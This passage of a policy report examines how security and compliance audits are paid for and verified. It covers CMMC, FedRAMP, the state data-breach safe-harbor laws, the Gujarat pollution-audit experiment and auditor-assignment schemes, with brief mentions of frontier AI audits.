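The Cyber AB asked the department to preserve the value of existing certificates and let assessments continue during any new rulemaking, warning that assessor firms could not survive another long gap. Redspin, which sells CMMC preparation and assessment support, acknowledged in its reply, *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026), that assessments had bottlenecks as well as costs. By contrast, EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the department's own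 compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Some proposals would reduce the cost of security itself. The Cyber AB suggested tax credits, grants or a secure computing environment that the government or a large contractor could provide, so that small firms would not have to build their own. The department was already testing such an environment, but GAO counted only 75 participants in July 2025. Other free services, including automated attempts to break into a firm's network, had more users but still reached a small share of the department's 200,000 suppliers. Unlike a review of documents, these services look directly for exploitable weaknesses.

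In September, while the comments were still under review, Davies criticized CMMC on different grounds, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". Davies argued that an assessment captures a single moment and that the framework protects data but ignores factory machinery. Both criticisms have merit. A ransomware attack that stops a production line can hurt the military without exposing any controlled information. But neither criticism supports a return to self-assessment, which follows the same three-year schedule and covers the same 110 requirements. The Cyber AB agreed with much of the criticism and proposed adding factory systems, simulated attacks and smaller follow-up assessments when a network changes.

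In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address CMMC's long-standing problems.

### FedRAMP keeps the decision in government hands

FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, gives the assessor less power than CMMC does. The cloud company hires and pays an accredited assessor, much as a defense contractor does, but the assessor only tests the service and reports the results. A government official reads the report and decides whether to authorize the service, and can reject a favorable report or ask for more evidence. A CMMC contracting officer sees only that a firm holds a certificate.

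This extra check depends on the official's attention and independence, and both can suffer when the agency badly needs a service with few competitors. Government review also takes staff time, so a program that requires it can develop a backlog even when there are plenty of assessors.

Other agencies can reuse an authorization instead of starting again, which makes it practical to do one thorough assessment for many buyers. But an error in the first decision then affects every agency that relies on it, and each has less reason to look closely because another has already approved the service. The error also gets harder to correct as more agencies come to depend on the service for their daily work, because withdrawing its authorization would disrupt all of them.

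FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of FedRAMP that began in 2025, aims to replace much of the written documentation with automated checks of a service's security settings. A provider can repeat these checks far more often than an assessor can visit, which could fix the problem of stale findings that Davies identified in CMMC. The checks could also make some paper compliance harder, because they can test whether multifactor login is switched on, not just whether a written policy requires it. Somebody still has to verify that the checks cover the whole system and measure the right things, particularly if the provider builds them.

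The two programs overlap when a defense contractor stores controlled information with a cloud provider. The contractor must first determine whether its outside IT supplier counts as a cloud provider, and The Cyber AB complains that the rules give too little guidance on this. If it does, the contractor must check whether the provider holds a valid FedRAMP authorization, which is confusing because two older versions of the standard coexist with 20x. If the provider has no authorization, the contractor must examine a large amount of evidence to decide whether the service is "equivalent" under a 2023 Pentagon memo. A small manufacturer thus ends up doing technical evaluation that an audit market should make unnecessary.

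The Cyber AB would let the department accept other evidence for cloud services, such as certification under the international standard ISO 27001 or a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's report on a company's security controls. Contractors would have more suppliers to choose from and pay for fewer duplicate assessments. But the department would depend on auditors it neither chose nor supervises, and on reports that may cover a different part of the supplier's system.

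### What purchasing power achieved

The CMMC record shows that a government can create a supply of auditors with little more than a credible promise of future demand. More than 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors qualified within six years, and for most of that time no contract required their services. The number of certified assessors grew by more than 70 percent between December 2025 and August 2026, which suggests that supply grows fastest when a deadline is close.

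Adoption was slower. Firms had obtained two thousand certificates before the general deadline, a real achievement for a program that many contractors expected to change again, and outside assessors had examined far more networks than government staff had managed to visit. But most of the firms that needed certificates did not yet have them. The firms certified early were probably better prepared than the rest, so their results are a poor guide to how the whole industry would have fared.

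The requirement's main weakness was that it was easy to suspend. The department needed two formal rules to impose it but suspended it with an announcement that took effect the same day. The suspension hurt the contractors and assessors that had moved first. If the government revives outside assessment, contractors may reasonably wait until the last moment to buy a certificate, and investors may want higher fees before paying to train assessors. A law that fixed the requirement for several years would reduce this risk, but it would also make a badly designed requirement harder to correct.

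None of these achievements is a security outcome. In 2021 GAO recommended that the department develop outcome-oriented performance measures for CMMC, and the department did so. Yet GAO's 2026 report contains no breach figures for certified or uncertified firms, and The Cyber AB's case that "CMMC is working" rests on the number of certificates and assessors. In 2026 the department asked industry seven questions, which covered costs, possible reforms and which controls firms thought had reduced their risk, but not how many breaches they had suffered.

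CMMC's phased rollout offered a good opportunity to test whether assessment reduces break-ins, because firms would have needed certificates at different times, depending partly on when their contracts came up for award. The department could have compared break-ins at firms that had to certify early with those at similar firms whose turn came later, using the same outside tests on both groups so that firms that were better at detecting break-ins did not appear less secure. That would have separated the effect of the assessment from the tendency of careful firms to volunteer first. FedRAMP is harder to evaluate this way because agencies are supposed to use authorized services, so there is no comparable group of unauthorized ones. For CMMC, the suspension removed the staggered deadlines the comparison needed.

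## Legal protection for firms that follow a security framework

Purchasing rules affect only firms that want government contracts. States can influence other firms, such as hospitals and shops, by changing the rules for lawsuits over data breaches. Ohio did this in 2018, and several states have since passed similar laws. Most of these laws protect firms that follow a recognized security framework, but none requires firms to hire an outside auditor.

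### Ohio's defense

In 2012 a breach at the insurer Nationwide exposed millions of records, and regulators spent five years investigating. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) recounts that the settlement talks kept returning to the question of what counts as reasonable security, which nobody could answer. Congress has given little guidance (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023), which left the states to work out an answer. Mike DeWine, then Ohio's attorney general, put the question to a group of experts in law, policy and technology. They proposed giving firms an economic reason to improve their security, because scaring them had not worked.

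The resulting law, which took effect on November 2, 2018, gives firms an affirmative defense. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* requires a firm to show that it has, and complies with, a written security program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The program must "reasonably conform" to a listed framework, and its scale must suit the firm's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools.

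The list includes NIST SP 800-171, FedRAMP's assessment framework, the ISO 27000 family and the controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. Hospitals, banks and other regulated firms can rely on the federal security rules for their industry. The payment card industry's standard counts only alongside another framework.

Locke Lord's *Safe Harbor Ports* (2021) explains that the defense bars the claim if the firm proves all this. The defense applies to tort claims alleging that poor security controls led to a breach. Customers can still sue for breach of contract, and the state can still bring enforcement actions, because the drafters failed to get protection from either into the bill. Curtiss therefore overstates the protection by describing it as "effective immunity from civil lawsuits".

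The law also defines a data breach narrowly, as the taking of personal data in a way that creates a risk of identity theft or other fraud. A ransomware attack that locks a hospital's computers without taking any data falls outside this definition, so a patient harmed by delayed treatment could sue as before. Curtiss cites a University of Minnesota study in which death rates among patients already in the hospital rose by 35 to 41 percent during ransomware attacks.

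A judge or jury decides whether the firm conformed, but only after a breach and a lawsuit. The firm files nothing in advance. Ray (2022) argues in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* that the listed frameworks in effect define reasonable security as a process. On that view, a firm that assessed its risks and chose sensible precautions can be reasonable even if an attacker got past them. This is fairer than judging firms solely by whether they were breached, but much of the evidence then comes from the firm's own documents.

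An auditor's report would help a firm prove its case, so the law gives firms some reason to buy one. That reason is weak because a firm has to pay for each audit renewal, but needs an expert witness only if it suffers a breach, gets sued and does not settle.

A defense contractor with a valid CMMC certificate could still fail Ohio's condition, unless its program also conformed to another framework on the list. Ohio gives firms one year to adopt a new version of their framework, so a firm relying on NIST SP 800-171 has had to conform to the third revision since May 2025. CMMC assessors still test against the second revision.

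### How other states changed the offer

Later laws differ in what a firm must show and what protection it gets. The table draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a comparison the law firm wrote for its clients.

| State and effective date | What the firm must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2010 | Compliance with the payment card standard, or encryption if it takes no cards | No damages for a breach, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
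| Ohio, 2018 | A written program that it follows and that conforms to a listed framework | A defense to tort claims |
| Utah, 2021 | A written program that it "reasonably" follows | A defense to any claim under Utah law over weak security, and sometimes over a poor response or late notice |
| Connecticut, 2021 | A program much like Ohio's | No punitive damages, except for gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct |
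| Iowa, 2023 | A program much like Ohio's, and a minimum level of spending | A defense to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024, and Nebraska, 2025 | No framework or program | No liability in class actions, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees and a program that conforms to a framework | No exemplary (punitive) damages |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | "Reasonable safeguards" and proper notice of the breach | No civil penalties, and a defense to suits under the state's breach notification law |

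In every state on the list, a court decides whether a firm sued after a breach has earned the protection.

Utah is more generous than Ohio in several ways. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) notes that a Utah firm can design its own "reasonable security program" instead of following a listed framework. The firm also has to comply only "reasonably" with its written program. Curtiss objects that a written program has little purpose if the firm does not have to follow it.

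Utah withholds the defense from a firm that had actual notice of a threat and failed to act in a reasonable time, if the threat then caused a breach. This seems fair, but it could also discourage audits, because an assessor who reports an unpatched server gives the firm actual notice. A firm that plans to fix the server has no reason to worry, but a firm that doubts it can afford the fix is legally safer without an audit.

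Connecticut's protection from punitive damages is probably worth little, because courts generally reserve those damages for reckless or deliberate conduct, which the law excludes. Firms also get only six months, not a year, to adopt a revised framework. Texas gives smaller firms the same kind of protection, and it may matter more. Gross negligence is one of the grounds for exemplary (punitive) damages in Texas, and Crowell & Moring list no exception for it in the Texas law.

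Iowa tried to replace vague factors with a number. Under its law, a security program is large enough if it costs at least as much as the firm's "maximum probable loss" from a breach. Quinn Emanuel expects this to make the law much less useful, because a firm with $5 million in probable losses would have to spend $5 million. But the law calculates the loss by multiplying the possible damage by its probability. If that means the yearly chance of a breach, a firm with a 2 percent chance of losing $5 million would have to spend only $100,000. The firm makes the calculation itself, and Curtiss worries that a crafty hospital could use poor data to justify a small budget. Spending is also a poor measure of protection, because the full price of a security product counts even if nobody has configured it.

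Tennessee and Nebraska limit class actions over data breaches without requiring firms to follow a security framework. Many victims lose too little to justify suing alone, so this limit removes much of a firm's exposure. A firm that was merely careless is protected whether or not it followed any security standard. Quinn Emanuel call Tennessee's law probably the most protective in the country, and it requires the least of firms. It gives them no new reason to buy an audit and weakens their existing one by reducing the threat of lawsuits. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbor bills in 2024.

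### The federal rule for health care

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA, the federal law that protects patients' records. Under H.R. 7898, which President Trump signed in January 2021, a health care organization that has followed "recognized security practices" for at least a year can get lower fines and shorter audits from HHS, according to Curtiss. H.R. 7898 does not give the organization a defense against lawsuits by patients.

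HHS decides whether the organization qualifies. It has an advantage over a jury, which sees only one hospital, because it sees many and can compare them. The one-year condition also prevents a hospital from setting up a program after a break-in and claiming credit for it. However, part of the reward is a shorter government audit, which reduces outside examination.

The benefit is small for a hospital that mainly fears class actions. Lehigh Valley Health Network settled one over a data breach for $65 million in 2024, and the federal rule would not have protected it. Curtiss wants Congress to go further and replace the state laws with a national affirmative defense, arguing that hospitals pass the cost of lawsuits on to patients. That is plausible, but a defense shifts some of the cost of a breach from patients in general to the patients whose records were stolen.

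### Whether anyone has used the defense

Eight years after Ohio's law took effect, web searches for rulings that cite its core section, 1354.02, find none in which a court applied the defense. These searches can miss rulings in court dockets and paid legal databases, and they do not cover the Utah and Connecticut laws. Curtiss also reports that courts had not tested these laws.

One Ohio court has discussed the section, after plaintiffs raised it. Following a breach at the state lottery in December 2023, players filed a proposed class action. They argued that because Ohio offers a defense to claims over poor security, firms and agencies must have a duty to provide good security. In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission* (2025), the Ohio Court of Claims rejected the argument because the statute also provides that it creates no right to sue. The court dismissed the case without considering whether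 the lottery's security conformed to any framework.

A legal database's copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018) lists one other related case, against the benefits company CBIZ. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal court threw out several claims but let the negligence claim continue. The Ohio defense covers negligence claims, but a firm can rarely win with it at that early stage because the firm must prove facts about its own program.

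The law may have had an effect despite the lack of rulings. Ohio's legislature expected it to discourage some suits and help courts dispose of others faster. State Senator Bob Hackett, a co-sponsor, suggested in 2022 that it was discouraging suits, in a remark that Curtiss quotes from Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*. Firms may also have used the defense to negotiate smaller settlements, which don't produce rulings.

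The silence would be just as easy to explain if the defense were worth little. To use it, a firm has to open its security records to the plaintiffs, including any warnings it ignored. When a breach affects people in many states, their lawyers may be able to sue elsewhere under another state's law. Hackett gave no figures on lawsuits with the suggestion, and according to the same article, it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response.

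Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security told Government Technology that Ohio's approach was "a promising model". The center publishes one of the frameworks on Ohio's list, so it benefits when states reward firms for following that framework. Searches of the web and a large archive of research papers found no study of whether breaches fell, or security spending rose, after any of these laws took effect.

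### How protection changes the incentive

A legal defense could weaken security even though it rewards firms for following a framework. For example, suppose a firm has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and would face $5 million in liability if one occurred. Its expected liability is $100,000 a year.

Suppose the state offers a defense that halves this liability on average, and the firm can qualify by improving its paperwork. Its expected cost falls to $50,000, although a breach is as likely as before. Halving the real risk to 1 percent would then save the firm another $25,000, compared with $50,000 without the defense. A security measure that halves the risk for $40,000 a year would therefore no longer be worth buying.

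The result reverses if the firm gets the defense only after someone verifies that it halved the risk. A firm that does not reduce its risk still expects to pay $100,000, while one that halves it expects to pay $25,000.

| Rule | Expected cost, risk unchanged | Expected cost, risk halved | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Defense for paperwork | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
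| Defense only for verified security | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

Verification has to be fairly good, though not perfect, for the defense to strengthen a firm's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose an auditor passes 95 percent of the firms that halved their risk and 90 percent of those that only improved their paperwork. Halving the risk then saves a firm $28,750 on average, far less than with no defense. If the auditor passes only 20 percent of the firms that just improved their paperwork, the saving rises to $63,750. With these numbers, the defense strengthens the incentive only if the auditor catches more than half of those firms.

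The audit also has to cost less than the protection is worth. A firm that has already halved its risk gains $25,000 a year from the protection. An assessment at the top of the Defense Department's estimate for CMMC costs about $39,000 a year, so this firm would improve its security and skip the audit. The protection would be worth the fee only if the firm's potential liability were about $8 million or more. A safe harbor that requires an audit will therefore appeal mainly to firms that face large lawsuits.

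Stronger incentives can also lead firms to spend too much on security. If $5 million is the full harm a breach would cause, halving the risk prevents $50,000 of harm a year, and the ordinary threat of a lawsuit already gives the firm the right incentive. A verified defense could lead it to spend $70,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm. The case for a safe harbor is stronger when firms pay less in lawsuits than the harm they cause, as happens when victims cannot trace a stolen identity to a particular breach. It is also stronger when courts are so unpredictable that firms see no connection between good security and winning.

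*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a paper on data law, describes the same difficulty in setting the terms of a safe harbor. Firms ignore the offer if the conditions are too demanding, but if the protection is too broad, they have less reason to prevent harm and other people bear the risk.

Supporters of the state laws can reply that paperwork alone does not qualify. Ohio requires a firm to comply with its own security program, and Crowell & Moring warn clients that "paper" compliance will not earn protection. A court also examines the firm after a breach, when investigators may already know which control failed. These safeguards should catch a firm that never turned on the multifactor login its policy required. They work less well if the case settles before anyone examines the evidence, or if the firm followed a weak program.

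### What happened when encryption earned an exemption

There is better evidence on an older kind of legal protection. In the 2000s most states passed laws requiring firms to notify people whose data had been lost or stolen. Many of these laws exempted encrypted data, which is unreadable without a key. Some states granted the exemption even if the thief also had the key. A hospital that installed encryption software could therefore avoid the expense and embarrassment of notifying patients.

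Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied whether hospitals with encryption software lost less data. They followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining an annual survey of hospital technology with a list of publicized breaches that volunteers had compiled from news reports and public records requests. In an average year, 1.9 percent of the hospitals had a publicized breach. Most breaches in the medical sector involved theft, lost equipment or fraud, and only 2 percent involved hacking.

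Hospitals with encryption had more publicized breaches. The difference was 1.2 percentage points a year when Miller and Tucker controlled only for state and year. It fell to 0.6 points when they also controlled for the hospital's size and finances, and to 0.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65) when they added its other computer systems. Measurable differences between hospitals thus accounted for two-thirds of the original gap. Hospitals with more patients and more electronic records had more to lose and more reason to encrypt. Unmeasured differences could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

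To deal with this problem, Miller and Tucker used an instrument, which is something that pushes some hospitals to encrypt but has no other connection to how often they lose data. Their instrument was the blanket exemption, which applied even if the key was compromised. The share of hospitals with encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it in states that adopted a blanket exemption, but only from 50 to 54 percent in states whose notification laws had none. If the exemption affected data losses only through encryption, any change in losses that accompanied the extra adoption was due to encryption. Using this method, they estimated that encryption raised the yearly chance of a publicized breach by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.9.

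One of several tests of the method was a falsification check in states whose notification laws did not apply to hospitals covered by HIPAA. An encryption exemption did not benefit those hospitals, so it should not have changed their behavior. Encryption rose by about 8 points in such states with an exemption and by about 7 points in those without one. The similar increases are good evidence that hospitals elsewhere were responding to the legal reward, but they do not rule out that the laws affected data losses, or news of them, in some other way.

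One such possibility is that notification laws made breaches easier for the volunteers to find. When Miller and Tucker dropped 39 cases that had become public through official state databases, the estimate fell only slightly, to 1.2 points. They also found no significant difference in breach rates between states that never passed a law and states that had not yet passed one. That comparison shows the two groups started at similar levels, but it doesn't show that their rates would have stayed similar without the laws.

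Miller and Tucker suggest that encryption leads to more breaches because staff take less care of laptops they believe are encrypted, and hospitals pay less attention to which employees can read the data. In the simpler analysis, encryption was associated with more lost equipment and more insider fraud, but not with more theft. Encryption also gives little protection when staff are careless with passwords. In 2006 a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from the back of a vehicle belonging to a nurse at a Detroit hospital. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

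The two economists acknowledge that the explanation is speculative. The larger estimate is also hard to believe, because an increase of 1.5 points is almost as big as the average risk. An earlier version of the analysis used a different statistical model and gave effects that they considered implausibly large. The study is better evidence that encryption failed to reduce publicized losses than that it nearly doubled them.

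The study also measures the number of breaches rather than the harm they caused. A lost laptop that nobody can read counts as much as one that exposes thousands of patients' records, so encryption could have protected patients without reducing the count. Hospitals reported only whether they used encryption, not how much of their data they encrypted. The sample leaned toward larger hospitals, and the figures predate the wave of ransomware attacks on health care. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found that the notification laws themselves had no effect on the number of breaches.

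Even with these limits, the hospital data shows that firms respond to a legal reward by meeting its conditions. The blanket exemption required encryption, and hospitals installed it. Miller and Tucker suggest that a hospital that encrypts for legal reasons may do it less thoroughly than one that wants to protect its data. Ohio's law requires a whole program, including control over who can see the data, which encryption did not provide. But while a court can fairly easily establish whether a hospital had encryption software, it is much harder to establish whether a whole program worked.

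Some states tried to tie the encryption exemption more closely to real protection. Indiana, Massachusetts, New York and several others withheld it if the key was compromised, so a hospital in the Detroit hospital's position would have had to notify its patients. Miller and Tucker counted these among the states without a blanket exemption, where encryption spread more slowly. They did not separate these states from those with no exemption, so their results don't show whether the stricter condition improved security or only reduced the use of encryption.

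## What changes when the audited firm pays the auditor

A defense contractor chooses and pays its own CMMC assessor and decides whether to hire the same one again when the certificate expires. The Defense Department relies on the certificate but has no say in these decisions.

Paying the auditor gives the contractor influence at every stage. Before the audit, the contractor can ask other firms which auditors are easy to please. During the audit, an auditor who finds a serious problem has to report it to the contractor, who is paying for the work. Afterwards, the contractor can hire a different auditor next time. The people a false report would mislead cannot fire the auditor and usually never learn that the report was false.

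Auditors paid by the firms they audit can produce biased results without taking bribes. Cynthia Giles, who studies carbon offset auditing, argues in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that auditors may read evidence in a client's favor without consciously deciding to. Giles and a colleague, Cary Coglianese, examined 95 offset projects already known to have greatly overstated their climate benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64 percent of the auditors still active at Verra, the largest offset registry, had validated at least one of these projects. The problem therefore extends beyond a few rogue firms, but the figure is not an error rate, since an auditor with hundreds of clients could easily have one bad project among them.

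In most outside audits of algorithms, the audited firm pays the auditor, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The best evidence on the effects of changing this arrangement comes from audits of industrial pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to get annual environmental audits. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify any who filed false reports.

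Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800), but plants paid an average of about 24,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

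The four economists worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit.
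3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, visiting unannounced to measure the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

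Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers had independent measurements for both groups. The table compares the two systems. Its figures covering all pollutants are the study's regression estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
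| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the limit, where it would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. More than half of the back-checks were over the limit. False reporting decreased under the new system but did not disappear. Auditors reported 39 percent of readings in that same range, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

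Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. A narrower comparison of the same firms' readings with back-checks found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

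### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

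The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, also an insignificant change. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but often stayed above the limit. Honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk of penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average difference, which falls to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

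The researchers measured the outcome as well as the paperwork, and CMMC and the state safe harbors lack this kind of evidence. They also found that honest auditing had the most effect where the regulator was prepared to act on what it learned.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant, including the plant's spending on pollution equipment, and the benefit at $7,300. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

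### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because random assignment, payment from a pool, the higher fee and the back-checks all began together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Only the accuracy bonus started later. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, which suggests that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker, though, because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors would get the bonus.

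The economists argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depended on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. Back-checks would do little if plants could still seek out lenient auditors, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement. This reasoning is sensible but untested. A government that adopts only one part, such as a rule that fees come from a pool, cannot assume it will get the same results.

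Gujarat adopted most of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose the pairings, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. India's 2025 national audit rules also use random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, a commentary, argues that Indian audits will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

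### Who pays for factory audits

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from overseas factories often send auditors to check working conditions. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It counted violations of rules on matters such as child labor, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety, and compared audits of the same factory at different times.

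The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8 percent fewer than when the brand paid. They recorded 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. More experienced teams recorded more violations, though each additional year added less. All-male teams recorded fewer than teams that included women.

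Payment was not randomly assigned, so something other than payment could explain part of the difference. The brand usually decided who would pay, and the auditing company's staff told the researchers that the choice did not depend on a factory's record or attitude. There were also no back-checks, so the researchers had to assume that a longer list of violations was more accurate. But an auditor who returns to a factory might record fewer violations either because of a friendly relationship with the managers or because familiarity helps clear up a misunderstanding.

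The effect of payment was far smaller than the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the factories that paid usually had not chosen the auditor, and a factory that cannot switch auditors has less power over the result. Another is that all these auditors worked for one international company, which had a reputation to protect with the brands.

### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

Each of the main alternatives removes a different part of the audited firm's influence.

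| Arrangement | How it should help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A central pool pays | The firm cannot withhold the fee or offer more for a good report | Someone must collect the money and set the right fee |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | A reputation for leniency wins no clients | The auditor may not suit the firm, which cannot leave |
| The buyer or insurer pays | The auditor works for someone who loses from a false report | Several buyers may pay for the same audit, or each may wait for another to pay |
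| The firm must change auditors regularly | Future fees are worth less, and a newcomer may notice what the last auditor missed | Each new auditor has to learn the business |
| The auditor may not sell consulting to the same client | The auditor has less income to lose by giving bad news | The firm must find and pay a separate adviser |

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for paying auditors from a central pool, but it tested the pool only in combination with assignment and back-checks. Audited firms can fund a pool without public money, as long as they cannot change what a particular auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment for a frontier AI audit not depend on its results. A flat fee meets that condition, but a developer that pays the auditor directly can still hire a different one next year.

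South Korea has used assigned auditors on a larger scale, for company accounts. Its regulators have chosen the auditors for selected companies, such as those with strong reasons to manipulate their profits. Under a broader system introduced in 2019, many companies choose their own auditor for six years and must then accept the regulator's choice for three.

The results conflict. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no evidence of better audits under the older, selective scheme, based on indirect signs of quality including audit hours and how much of a company's profit rested on its managers' accounting judgments. *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (Kim and Kim) linked the newer system to better accounts, mainly because companies smoothed their profits less from year to year. A study commissioned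 by the Korean regulator found no clear improvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. None of these studies had the equivalent of a back-check, so they could not compare the accounts with companies' actual finances.

Korean audit fees rose by 84 percent in four years, Asia Business Daily reported. Assignment explains only part of this, because the same reforms introduced standard audit hours and audits of internal controls. But a company with an assigned auditor cannot threaten to leave, so it has less power to negotiate the fee. Gujarat's flat fee avoided this problem. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies* reported that companies with newly assigned auditors complained of high fees, intense audits and disputes between their old and new auditors, while investment banks, pension funds and rating agencies viewed the system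 favorably. Those groups rely on company accounts without paying for the audits, so we would expect this disagreement given the conflict of interest.

The factory study supports having the buyer pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings, where Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The same reasoning supports payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but comparable evidence is lacking. A buyer's interests can also be mixed, since a brand with a rush order may not want to hear that the factory failed.

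Regular rotation did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, where false reports were common even with the three-year limit in force. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. The factory study gives some support for rotating the individuals who carry out audits, which is cheaper than changing firms. In Korea, Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that one measure of doubtful accounting fell from 0.016 to zero in the year before companies received an assigned auditor. Companies argue that the prospect of any replacement would have had the same effect. They may be partly right, since an outgoing auditor has reason to worry about what any successor will find, but that worry is probably greater when the client cannot choose the successor.

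The case for banning auditors from selling consulting rests mostly on how much money is involved. In 2010, 44 percent of the Gujarat plants under the old system hired an environmental consultant, often under pressure from the regulator, and paid an average of 34,000 rupees, more than the price of an audit. Audit firms sold this service too. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they could make a lot of money selling other services. US law has restricted the services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A ban is harder to apply where few people have the necessary skills. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting former employees of AI developers work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it.

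### Whether reputation is enough

Defenders of client-paid auditing can reply that auditors depend on their reputations. If investors or regulators stop believing an auditor, its approval becomes worthless to clients. People who relied on a false report might also sue, which gives auditors another reason to report accurately. On this view, a firm with good results should be willing to pay extra for an auditor that outsiders trust.

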